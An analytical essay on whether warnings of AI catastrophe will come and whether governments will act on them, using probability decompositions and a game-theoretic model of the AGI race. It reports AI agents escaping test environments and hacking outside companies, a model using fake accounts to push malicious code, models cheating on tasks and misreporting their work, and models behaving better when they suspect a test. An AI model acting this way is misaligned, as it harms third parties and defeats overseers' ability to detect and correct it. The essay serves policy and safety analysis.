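# Will warnings of an AI catastrophe come, and will institutions act on them?

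## The two claims and the two camps

In debates about artificial intelligence, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that gives evidence of a larger AI danger while there is still time to act. The catastrophes people have in mind range from AI-assisted biological attacks to AI systems that humans can no longer stop. A society that could count on getting an early warning and heeding it would have less reason to stop AI development beforehand. So people who argue about AI policy often argue about warnings, and they tend not to separate the expectation that a warning will come from the expectation that the world will respond well to it.

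After an incident in July 2026, people disagreed about what should follow but hardly about whether a warning had come. During an internal test of hacking skill, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as a "warning shot" for the company and for the world. OpenAI promised stronger safeguards and said it would slow the growth of its models' capabilities when safety required it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, also spoke of a warning shot and urged the US government to act before a disaster. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support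 work on tools for slowing AI progress. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants frontier development to stop, called the letter too little, too late, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026).

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, that train the most capable AI models of their day. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight, according to an OpenAI definition that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Barnett and Scher (2025) use the term in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* for the extreme case, in which AI disempowers humanity and probably drives it extinct.

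### Arrival, recognition, response

The arrival claim is that at least one warning shot will occur before an AI catastrophe. The response claim is that, once a warning shot occurs, governments and developers will act on it adequately and in time. "In time" means before the point of no return, after which governments could no longer restrain AI development.

A common forecast combines the two claims by predicting that a limited AI disaster, a "Chernobyl moment", will shock the great powers into cooperating. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic study of the race to build human-level AI, disputes the second part. Its model implies that the race would continue after such a disaster unless the disaster also changed what the racers stand to gain or lose.

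Evidence for one claim is rarely evidence for the other. The arrival claim depends largely on how AI systems behave. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the reasoning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Weak systems are easier to correct than strong ones, and worse at foreseeing when they will be caught. If AI systems tend to seek power against their makers' wishes, developers will plausibly see it first in systems they can still control. (Carlsmith reserved "warning shot" for misbehaviour of this kind. In the broader sense, a terrorist attack with an AI-designed weapon would also count.) But more capable systems can better predict which behaviour humans are looking for, so visible misbehaviour may become rarer as systems improve, even if nobody has fixed the cause. Carlsmith allows that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short or even absent, because a system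 that understands enough to see power as useful may soon, or already, understand enough to avoid getting caught.

The response claim depends on what people do. Carlsmith thinks early warnings are plausible but calls it overoptimistic to rely on them. If the problem is hard, attention may not produce a solution. Developers may settle for a patch. For example, a system penalised for lying may learn to avoid only the lies its trainers would detect. Some developers may understand the danger and go ahead anyway, for profit or to keep up with a rival, which puts pressure on more careful developers to follow.

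Before institutions respond to a warning, decision-makers must recognize it, which means accepting that an event is evidence of the larger danger. Recognition can fail early. In late May 2026, one OpenAI team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know the board existed or understand what the messages meant. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists earlier events that it argues should have alarmed Washington but mostly did not. For example, Anthropic disclosed in April that its Mythos model had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages, but the disclosure was deep in a 244-page document.

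People can also take an event seriously but miss the warning because they read it as evidence of something else. In *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*, Muncaster (2026) quotes Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, who blamed the July break-in on the humans who designed the experiment and kept it running. Digital Spirits reports that fifteen Republican state attorneys general faulted OpenAI for lacking reasonable controls. Officials who see only negligence might respond vigorously, with fines and security audits, but never ask whether a better-guarded model would still be misaligned. *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a worse hypothetical case in which a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon and AI companies conclude that they must hurry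 to build a better AI for pandemic defence.

The probability that the world gets a warning and makes good use of it is *a* × *n* × *r*, where *a* is the probability that a warning shot arrives, *n* is the probability that decision-makers recognise it if it does, and *r* is the probability that they then act adequately and in time. The response claim covers *n* and *r* together. Suppose, for illustration, that one person puts arrival at 90% and the two later steps together at 20%, while another puts arrival at 20% and the later steps at 90%. Both get an overall probability of 18% and will probably think it reckless to wait, but it would take quite different evidence to change each person's mind.

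### Four combinations

A person can accept or reject each claim, so there are four possible positions. For someone who doesn't expect a warning, the response claim becomes the hypothetical claim that governments would act well if they got one.

| Will a warning shot arrive? | Would the response be adequate? | Policy this suggests | What would undercut that policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue development, watch closely, tighten rules as warnings come | A warning that passes without adequate action |
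| Yes | No | Act now, and prepare institutions to make better use of the next warning | An adequate response to a warning |
| No | Yes | Act now on the evidence at hand, and look for hidden dangers with deliberate tests | A warning shot |
| No | No | Act now, and expect no help from events | A warning shot and an adequate response to it |

A person who thinks no warning will come and a person who thinks no one will act on it can sign the same petition. One alarming event short of catastrophe would prove the first person wrong. Proving the second wrong would also take a prompt and sufficient response to that event.

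Their reasons also affect what "acting now" should include. People who doubt that warnings will come have reason to fund tests that provoke misbehaviour in a contained setting, since they don't expect events to supply the evidence. More evidence is less useful to people who doubt that institutions will respond, and they would rather have officials, draft laws and inspectors ready before the next warning.

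The claims also differ in how anyone could settle them. A single event can confirm the arrival claim, but only a catastrophe without warning could refute it, and by then it would be too late for the refutation to help. Evidence on the response claim accumulates over time, and each warning that governments ignore counts against it. That evidence is never quite conclusive, because a defender can always reply that the event was too small or that legislatures need more time.

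The size of a warning also complicates the arrival claim. A warning shot, as defined, has no minimum size, so a person can accept that one has already arrived and still doubt that a warning clear enough to move governments ever will. *Will there be warning shots?* leans that way. It answers its title question with "maybe" and expects any signs that do come to be ambiguous, since an AI system weak enough to fail visibly may also look too weak to worry about.

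### Pause advocates and incrementalists

A pause advocate wants governments to halt or prohibit frontier AI development now, without waiting for further evidence. *Will there be warning shots?* ends with that demand. More than 1,000 experts and public figures, including Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, have called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every cognitive task. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that they would lift the ban only once there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and strong public support. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, say a halt would need an international "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. They want this to lead at some point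 to a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that might have to last decades.

These demands differ. A ban on superintelligence would leave companies free to train lesser models. Barnett and Scher want to build the capacity for a halt first and use it once the political will exists, so they are among the more patient members of the camp. Protesters who marched on AI companies' headquarters in the summer of 2026 asked for even less. They wanted each chief executive to state formally that the company would pause if all the others did.

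Incrementalists want development to continue while developers and governments tighten safeguards and rules as evidence comes in. They favour laws on incident reporting, outside testing and, above all, if-then commitments, in which a developer names a dangerous capability in advance and promises specific measures if a model reaches it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) says such commitments partly avoid the need for prediction, but adds that at national scale they demand a lot of governments, which must know well before a model crosses a threshold who will act and with what authority. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a defensive reason to continue. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for powerful, aligned AI to protect against other AI, but that this must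 not become an excuse for recklessness.

This camp is also mixed, with some members trusting voluntary promises and others wanting binding law. Some of these promises include a commitment to halt development. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of its safety policy, until it can build better controls. Such a pledge depends on small-scale versions of both claims, because the developer has to notice the capability before it does serious harm and then keep its word. Several outside experts thought the July incident may have crossed the critical line, according to Fortune, but as of late July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

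Some people sit between the camps. The signatories of the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", ask only for the tools to pace AI development, which means deliberately slowing improvement in the most capable models without stopping it. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), points out that a person can therefore sign while believing that the evidence does not yet justify using those tools. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, opposes a halt by any one company, which he thinks would slow the field by less than 10%. But he wants work on a coordinated slowdown to begin at once, because coordination takes a long time and people could make the same argument for waiting another year next year.

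### What counts as adequate

People can interpret the word "adequately" in the response claim differently. Responses fall roughly into five levels, from the least constraint on developers to the most.

1. Attention: journalists, officials and the public discuss the event. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had automated most of its work with the Claude model; the news made front pages, and by Digital Spirits' account the urgency had gone within a month.
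2. Inquiry: someone with standing investigates. In August 2026 the leaders of a US House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing.
3. Voluntary change: a developer alters its own conduct without legal compulsion. OpenAI delayed some of its training runs after the July incident.
4. Binding rule: a law obliges developers to do something or refrain from it. California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents.
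5. Verified limit on development: governments cap what developers may build and check that they comply. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, imagines the United States and China agreeing to forgo training runs above a set size until alignment tests reach a set standard, with a way for each to check on the other.

The levels rank kinds of response, so a higher level is not always a stronger measure. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act apply only to incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face break-in. Its voluntary training delay may well have cost it more than either law did.

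Two people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about the response claim. Suppose both think (the numbers are again invented) that the next warning has a 95% chance of leading at least to an inquiry, a 50% chance of leading at least to a binding rule, and a 3% chance of leading to a verified limit. One regards a binding rule as adequate and gives the response claim a 50% chance. The other accepts nothing less than a verified limit and gives it 3%. Their disagreement is about how much action is enough, though it will sound like one about how governments behave. The dispute between the camps could also come from this difference in standards, in addition to differing forecasts of whether warnings will come and how institutions will respond.

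What a person counts as an adequate response probably depends partly on how hard they think alignment is. Someone who expects tighter test environments and better monitoring to keep models under control can be satisfied with voluntary changes that a law later makes compulsory. Barnett and Scher expect loss of control by default if companies build superintelligence soon, and they judge every path except the Off Switch and Halt unacceptably dangerous. By that standard, even a quickly passed reporting law would be a failed response.

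Even people who insist on the fifth level can want different things from it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes "Plan A" from "Plan S". Under Plan A, the leading countries agree to raise AI capabilities slowly and reach superintelligence within a decade or two. Under Plan S, they agree not to raise AI capabilities at all.

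## Measuring which claim produces the disagreement

Two people who disagree about waiting for a warning can look for the source of their disagreement by writing down their probabilities and exchanging them one at a time. It helps to separate the quality of a response from its speed, so replace *n* and *r* with *d*, the probability that governments and developers recognise a warning and respond adequately, and *t*, the probability that an adequate response comes in time. With *a* still standing for arrival, the probability that waiting for a warning pays off is

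*q* = *a* × *d* × *t*

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For example, a government that has responded adequately is probably more capable than most, so *t* should be higher than the chance that an average government would be quick enough. All three are also conditional on a catastrophe coming unless someone prevents it, because a warning is only useful if there is a danger.

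Carlsmith used the same method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate the risk itself, multiplying the probabilities of six premises. He cautioned that such numbers are subjective and that the claims behind them are imprecise. The probabilities and costs in the examples below are even less reliable because they are invented. They can help locate a disagreement, but they are not forecasts.

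### Exchanging probabilities

Person A thinks a warning is more likely than not but has little faith in institutions. Person B is fairly confident about both. Person C trusts institutions as much as B does but doubts that they will get a warning.

| | Arrival (*a*) | Response (*d*) | Timing (*t*) | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| A with B's arrival | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
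| A with B's response | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| A with B's timing | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.048 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.432 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.048 |

A's *q* hardly changes if A adopts B's view of arrival or timing, but it becomes six times as large if A adopts B's view of the response. A and B could therefore agree on whether a warning will come and still disagree almost as much as before.

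B's *q* is 14.4 times A's, the product of factors of 1.5 for arrival, 6 for response and 1.6 for timing. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, in which arrival accounts for about 15% of the gap, response for 67% and timing for 18%. These shares are the same whether we start with A's numbers and switch to B's or the reverse. Differences in percentage points depend on the starting point. Replacing A's response estimate with B's raises A's *q* by 15 points, while replacing B's with A's lowers B's *q* by 36 points.

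For B and C, arrival is the whole dispute. Their ninefold gap in *q* comes entirely from *a*, and one undeniable warning would close it. The same warning would take A only from 0.03 to 0.05. (The logarithmic shares are no use for comparing A with C, because those two differ in opposite directions on arrival and response. Arrival's share would be minus 381%.)

Researchers have looked for the claims that cause forecasters to disagree about AI risk. Two people who disagree can do the same without a study, provided they mean the same thing by "warning" and "adequate".

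### From probability to policy

A low *q* is a reason to act now only if acting now would do better. Suppose that a catastrophe has probability *p* if nobody does anything, and would cause a loss *L*. Acting now removes a share *e* of the risk. Waiting removes a share *q*, if an adequate and timely response averts the catastrophe completely. The expected loss from waiting is then *pL*(1 − *q*), and the expected loss from acting now is *pL*(1 − *e*) plus whatever extra it costs, for instance in delayed benefits from AI. Acting now is better when

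extra cost < *pL*(*e* − *q*)

With *p* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, A should accept an extra cost of up to 0.094*L*, B up to 0.0136*L*, and C up to 0.0904*L*. A and C will usually vote the same way because their limits are close. Anyone whose *q* is above 0.5 would reject the policy even if it were free.

That last result looks wrong, and it comes from treating acting and waiting as mutually exclusive. A country that acts now may still get a warning later and use it to reduce the remaining risk. If acting now leaves *q* unchanged, the limit becomes *pLe*(1 − *q*), which is 0.097*L* for A and 0.0568*L* for B. This quadruples B's limit and leaves A's less than twice as large. A strict halt would probably reduce the supply of warnings, since developers would train fewer new systems that could misbehave. The right figure for B is then likely between 0.0136*L* and 0.0568*L*. Lighter measures, such as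 incident reporting, could even raise *q*.

People who agree on *q* can still reach different policies. Suppose two people both put *q* at 0.1 and *e* at 0.5, and use the simpler rule. If one thinks catastrophe has a 2% chance and the other 20%, their limits on acceptable cost are 0.008*L* and 0.08*L*. Carlsmith's own estimate of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 rose from about 5% in April 2021 to above 10% in May 2022, and doubling *p* doubles the acceptable cost even if views about warnings stay the same. Differences over *e* can matter just as much. Someone who expects secret projects to continue through a halt might set *e* at 0.15, which lowers a limit of 0.08*L* to 0.01*L*. Two people might also accept the same limit but disagree about whether a halt would exceed it. If a person counts all future generations in *L*, almost any ordinary cost is small by comparison,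 and the decision depends almost entirely on whether *e* is larger than *q*.

### The symmetry objection

A's low opinion of institutions invites the objection that if governments will not respond adequately to a warning, they should be even less likely to accept a halt before one. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, supports this objection: "Without a warning shot, humans tend not to act." The essay gives the example of someone who knew that a diet of pizza with extra ham and cheese was unhealthy but continued it until a routine blood test came back with bad numbers. The objection assumes that governments behave the same way.

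Setting *e* at 0.5 hid this problem by assuming that governments would agree to act. Let *h* be the probability that they accept a halt without a warning, and suppose generously that a halt would remove all of the risk, so that *e* = *h*. If *h* is at most 0.1, which is A's probability of an adequate response after a warning, A's limit under the simpler rule falls from 0.094*L* to 0.014*L*, almost exactly B's. The objection shows that A should expect less from asking for a halt, but not that a halt would be a bad idea, because the limit now applies to expected cost and a halt that governments refuse costs very little.

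Even so, A has reason to ask. Leaving downsides aside, asking now is better than waiting whenever *h* is greater than *a* × *d* × *t*, or equivalently, whenever *h*/*d* is greater than *a* × *t*. For A, *a* × *t* is 0.3, so governments need only be more than 30% as likely to accept a halt unprompted as to respond adequately to a warning. The threshold is this low because a halt now does not depend on a warning coming or on a late response being quick enough. It is 8% for C and 72% for B. The symmetry objection is therefore stronger against someone who expects early warnings than against someone who doubts they will come. It is also stronger if "adequate" means only a new reporting law, since governments pass those far more readily than they halt an industry.

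Pause advocates also reply that campaigning and preparation raise both chances. People need some idea of the danger before they can see an event as an example of it, and giving them that idea takes the same work whether or not an event is coming. Suppose a campaign raises *h* from 0.02 to 0.05 and A's *d* from 0.1 to 0.3. The chance that either an early halt or a response to a warning averts the catastrophe then rises from about 4.9% to about 13.6%, which makes the campaign look well worth running.

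But about two thirds of that improvement comes from the better response to a warning. The total would have reached 7.9% if only *h* had risen, and 10.8% if only *d* had. So on these numbers the reply succeeds largely because a warning may come, and a pause advocate who is sure that none will come can't claim most of the improvement. The reply also doesn't favour a halt over other preparations. Incrementalists who want trained inspectors and draft laws ready for the next incident can make the same argument. The reply also assumes that persuasion before an event still has an effect when the event comes. That is plausible, but years of predicting disaster could also make advocates less credible or turn AI risk into a partisan issue, which might lower *d*.

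### When an event counts as a warning

This arithmetic works only if people can identify a warning without looking at how others react to it. The essayist Gwern doubts that they can, arguing in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so one person can call it a warning and another a minor bug that the developer has already patched. Gwern's main example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023. Many people found the threats funny because everyone knew that Sydney could not carry them out. Developers patched the behaviour, people set Sydney's lines to music, and later models that could imitate the persona caused little surprise.

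Gwern points out that a system too weak to do harm will usually look clumsy when it tries, much as a small child's threats do. People who survive a series of near misses can also take them as proof of safety. Some people draw that conclusion from the Cold War, when commanders came close to using nuclear weapons several times and no city was hit. Engineers call this pattern normalisation of deviance, in which staff see a fault cause no accident, stop worrying about it, and keep running the plant until several faults coincide and cause one.

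Gwern therefore calls "warning shot" a "viciously circular definition", in which someone promises to be convinced by whatever event convinces them. This circularity misleads people who exchange probabilities. Suppose A and B agree that an event counts as a warning only if it prompts an adequate response. The response claim is then true by definition, apart from timing, so *d* is 1 for both of them. A's arrival probability drops to 0.06 and B's to 0.54. Their beliefs about the world haven't changed, and their *q*s are still 0.03 and 0.432, but arrival now accounts for 82% of the gap. If they instead count every odd chatbot output as a warning, *a* is 1 for both, and the response accounts for 82%.

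Gwern's conclusion that there will be no warning shots goes too far. An event can be good evidence of a danger even if nobody treats it as such, just as a smoke alarm in an empty house is evidence of fire. Gwern describes a failure of recognition, which belongs in *d*. The argument is also weaker for events that do harm. If an AI-assisted attack killed hundreds of people, officials might blame the wrong cause, but they would be very unlikely to dismiss the attack as adorable. A and B could avoid this problem by describing the event in advance without including people's reaction to it. One such description is "An AI agent escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's systems", and an event in July 2026 counts as a warning by that description.

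They would also need to say how strong a warning they mean. Early, weak warnings are likely to arrive and leave plenty of time to act, but they persuade few people. A late, decisive warning might persuade nearly everyone, but by the time an AI system can do something that alarming, it may be almost too late to act. Suppose the early warnings have *a* = 0.95, *d* = 0.05 and *t* = 0.9, and the late one has *a* = 0.4, *d* = 0.7 and *t* = 0.15. Each gives a *q* of about 0.04, or roughly 0.08 for the two together if they are independent. Someone who doesn't separate the two kinds can combine the arrival and timing of the early kind with the persuasiveness of the late kind and get 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.6, which is far higher than either scenario supports.

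Whether warnings come probably affects whether institutions act on them. If people get used to weak warnings, as Gwern thinks they did with Sydney, each one makes them less likely to respond to the next. But an incident could also make a response to the next one more likely, if it leaves behind inquiries and half-finished bills that are ready to use.

### Whether warnings will become rarer

In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, gave the optimistic case for arrival. If progress is gradual and the danger is real, people should see signs of it well before the situation is out of hand. Presumably, Garfinkel added, they then won't plough ahead with systems that keep failing in horrible and confusing ways. (The second sentence is a version of the response claim.)

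Carlsmith argues, however, that warning signs may become rarer as AI systems get better at predicting what humans will catch. Developers who see less misbehaviour could then believe that they have solved the earlier problems, or that those problems arose because earlier systems weren't intelligent enough. The most important warnings are also hard to get early, because a system that behaves well in testing while planning to seek power after release must already understand itself, its makers and the difference between a test and real use. Carlsmith acknowledges that humans may also get better at detecting misbehaviour over the same period.

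Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass the safety tests 99% of the time. If a misaligned model would be naive, it would pass only 40% of the time, and a pass would lower the developer's probability of misalignment to 29%. If a misaligned model would be strategic, it would pass 95% of the time, and a pass would lower the probability only to 49%. In the strategic case the developer learns almost nothing from the pass, though the test report looks the same in both cases.

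Models now often suspect that they are being tested. In one test reported by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news story, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives this figure. UK AISI warned in December 2026 that humans are finding AI systems harder to oversee. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers commonly use one AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning, and that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

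The 96% figure is weak evidence by itself about whether warnings will come. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and these cases really were evaluations. Carlsmith's argument depends on whether a model can tell tests from ordinary work and behaves differently as a result. If a model always suspected a test, and behaved well whenever it suspected one, it would behave well in ordinary work too.

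There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic had reviewers look inside its models for signs that they were treating a situation as a test and letting this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the reviewers found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

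Two experiments suggest that some models misbehave less when they think they are being tested. In the earlier one, summarised in *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI models. Removing signs of test awareness raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. In November 2026, peralice reported the second in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, which gave Anthropic models a programming task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but reduced that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2's behaviour on other tasks also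 fits Carlsmith's worry well. It almost never cheated in most of the environments that peralice's group had built as traps, yet it still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with an exploitable flaw, and it seemed to overclaim and give false accounts of its work about as often as another recent Anthropic model.

OpenAI's own comparison, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, points the other way. It compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct description improved its score substantially, and a wrong one lowered it. So current tests may exaggerate misbehaviour, and produce more warnings than real use would justify, because models guess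 wrongly what the examiner wants. This is only partly reassuring, because a model that guessed correctly would presumably do better on the test, and Carlsmith expects more capable systems to guess better.

Test awareness can even produce a warning. In a hacking exercise at AISI, the earlier model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one of these, it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid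 grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count behaviour like this as important evidence of an alignment failure, even though it is easy to dismiss on the ground that the model thought nothing was real. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Carlsmith had predicted this kind of ambiguity.

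Capable models were still misbehaving where people could see it in 2026, which is therefore hard to reconcile with C's arrival probability of 0.1 if C means warnings of any strength. C could still defend 0.1 for a decisive warning, and the evidence on test awareness gives that some support. That evidence may matter even more for timing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour of an earlier Mythos model was discovered only once Anthropic's staff were using the model internally, after a 24-hour alignment review. If models learn to pass tests that they recognise, more warnings will come from models already in use. That leaves less time to respond, so *a* could stay high while *t* falls.

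## Models and graded scenarios of the response

A warning that everyone recognises can still fail if they are racing each other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, models this problem as a game between two players, representing the United States and China. Both are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. Either can deploy its AGI at any time, which ends the game. The country that deploys is the leader and the other is the follower.

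### Why a worse disaster doesn't slow the race

The payoffs depend on five quantities. *V* is the value of AGI if it works as intended, and *I* is what the leader invests to deploy it. π is the probability that AGI deployed at that moment is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research. *D* is the loss that each country suffers if the AGI is unsafe, and *S* is the follower's share of the prize if it is safe. The expected payoffs are

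leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A country is indifferent between leading and following when these are equal. The disaster term, (1 − π)*D*, is in both payoffs, because a misaligned AGI hurts the country that held back as much as the one that deployed it. Subtracting it from both sides leaves (1 − 2*S*)π*V* = *I*, so the value at which a country stops being willing to follow is

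*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

*D* has dropped out. However bad the disaster would be, each country prefers to deploy once AGI is worth more than this threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *I* = 1, π = 0.8, *D* = 20 and the follower gets nothing. The threshold is 1.25. A country with no rival would wait until AGI was worth 6.25, because it would take into account an expected loss of 4 from disaster. If AGI is worth 3, the expected payoff is −2.6 for leading and −4 for following, so each country would rather lead even though both expect to lose. Doubling *D* changes the payoffs to −6.6 and −8, but leading is still better by 1.4.

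Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here 1.25 to 6.25, the "suicide region". It widens as *D* grows, because the upper threshold rises while the lower one stays fixed. The published proof has a sign error, but the conclusion holds. Nuclear deterrence differs from the AGI race, where holding back gives no protection. A country that doesn't strike first in a nuclear standoff can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back.

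The follower's payoff assumes, however, that the other country deploys, and neither formula covers the case where both wait. Suppose mutual waiting is worth 0 to each country. Deploying alone would then lower a country's expected payoff from 0 to −2.6, so neither has a reason to deploy if it is confident that the other won't. *D* doesn't cancel in this comparison, so a worse disaster makes waiting more attractive. The cancellation therefore applies to a country that is sure its rival is about to deploy. Two countries that could check on each other might respond to a warning quite differently.

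Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is the default. In an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, the players choose before the race starts, and cooperation can be stable if the losses from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gains. Tan also accepts that reliable monitoring would help for a while, because a leader that knew its rival was years from deploying could go back to weighing its own gains and losses. Near the end, though, the slower country might learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and launch an unsafe system first.

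### How a warning could speed the race up

Warning shots in the model include an AI trading agent that sets off a financial crash and a grid-management system that cuts power to hospitals. Tan assumes that such an event raises both countries' estimates of *D*, which does not change the threshold.

But an AI accident is at least as likely to make people think that AGI is less safe, which lowers π. Unlike *D*, π is in the formula, because an AGI that fails brings its owner no prize. Lowering π from 0.8 to 0.3 in the example raises the threshold from 1.25 to 3.33, and neither country would then hurry to deploy an AGI worth 3. So a warning can slow the race even without a change in the rules. But the effect is small when the prize is large. If AGI were worth 100 times what it cost to deploy, π would have to fall below 1% before leading stopped being worthwhile.

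A warning can also make things worse. If each country trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, *D* no longer cancels. With no prize for the follower, the advantage of leading becomes

π(own)*V* − *I* + *D*(π(own) − π(rival))

The last term, which Tan calls the "saviour premium", is the benefit of preventing a more careless rival from deploying. Suppose each country gives itself a 0.8 chance of building AGI safely and its rival 0.7. If *D* is 5, the threshold is 0.625, half of what it would be without the premium. If a warning persuades both countries that *D* is really 10, the threshold falls to zero, and each would deploy an AGI with no economic value to keep the other from going first. Tan finds similar reasoning among AI executives such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who argues that the company must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

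The direction of this effect should depend on whose system failed. A developer whose own agents have caused an accident may come to judge itself less safe than its rival. Its premium then turns negative, and a larger *D* gives it more reason to hold back. The rival may draw the opposite conclusion and speed up.

### What would break the result

Tan proposes two changes to the payoffs. One is private liability, under which a country or company posts a deposit before deploying and forfeits it if it deploys unsafely. Only the leader can lose this money, so it doesn't cancel. If the deposit is *P*, the threshold becomes

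*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*P*) / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

A planner who counted both countries' losses would wait until AGI was worth 11.25 in the example. To raise the threshold that far, *P* would have to be 2*D*, or 40. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin as collateral, but a smaller deposit of 10 still raises the threshold to 3.75, enough to deter both countries when AGI is worth 3.

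In the formula, the leader loses the deposit only if its AGI turns out to be misaligned, but Tan proposes that the leader forfeit it for any deployment without independent safety certification, since nobody could collect after an extinction. The loss would then be certain, so a deposit of 8 would deter uncertified deployment as strongly as a deposit of 40 does in the formula. That makes the proposal more practical than the "double liability rule" suggests, provided that certification is reliable.

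The other change is to share the prize, for instance through an agreement to distribute the profits from AGI (a windfall clause). As the share *S* approaches one half, the threshold goes to infinity, because a country gains nothing by being first. In the example, a share of 44% produces the planner's threshold, and a little over 29% removes the rush when AGI is worth 3. Tan thinks liability might fail without sharing, because a country might pay any penalty for permanent dominance. In this model, a warning would change the race if it led governments to adopt such measures, which belong at the top two levels of response.

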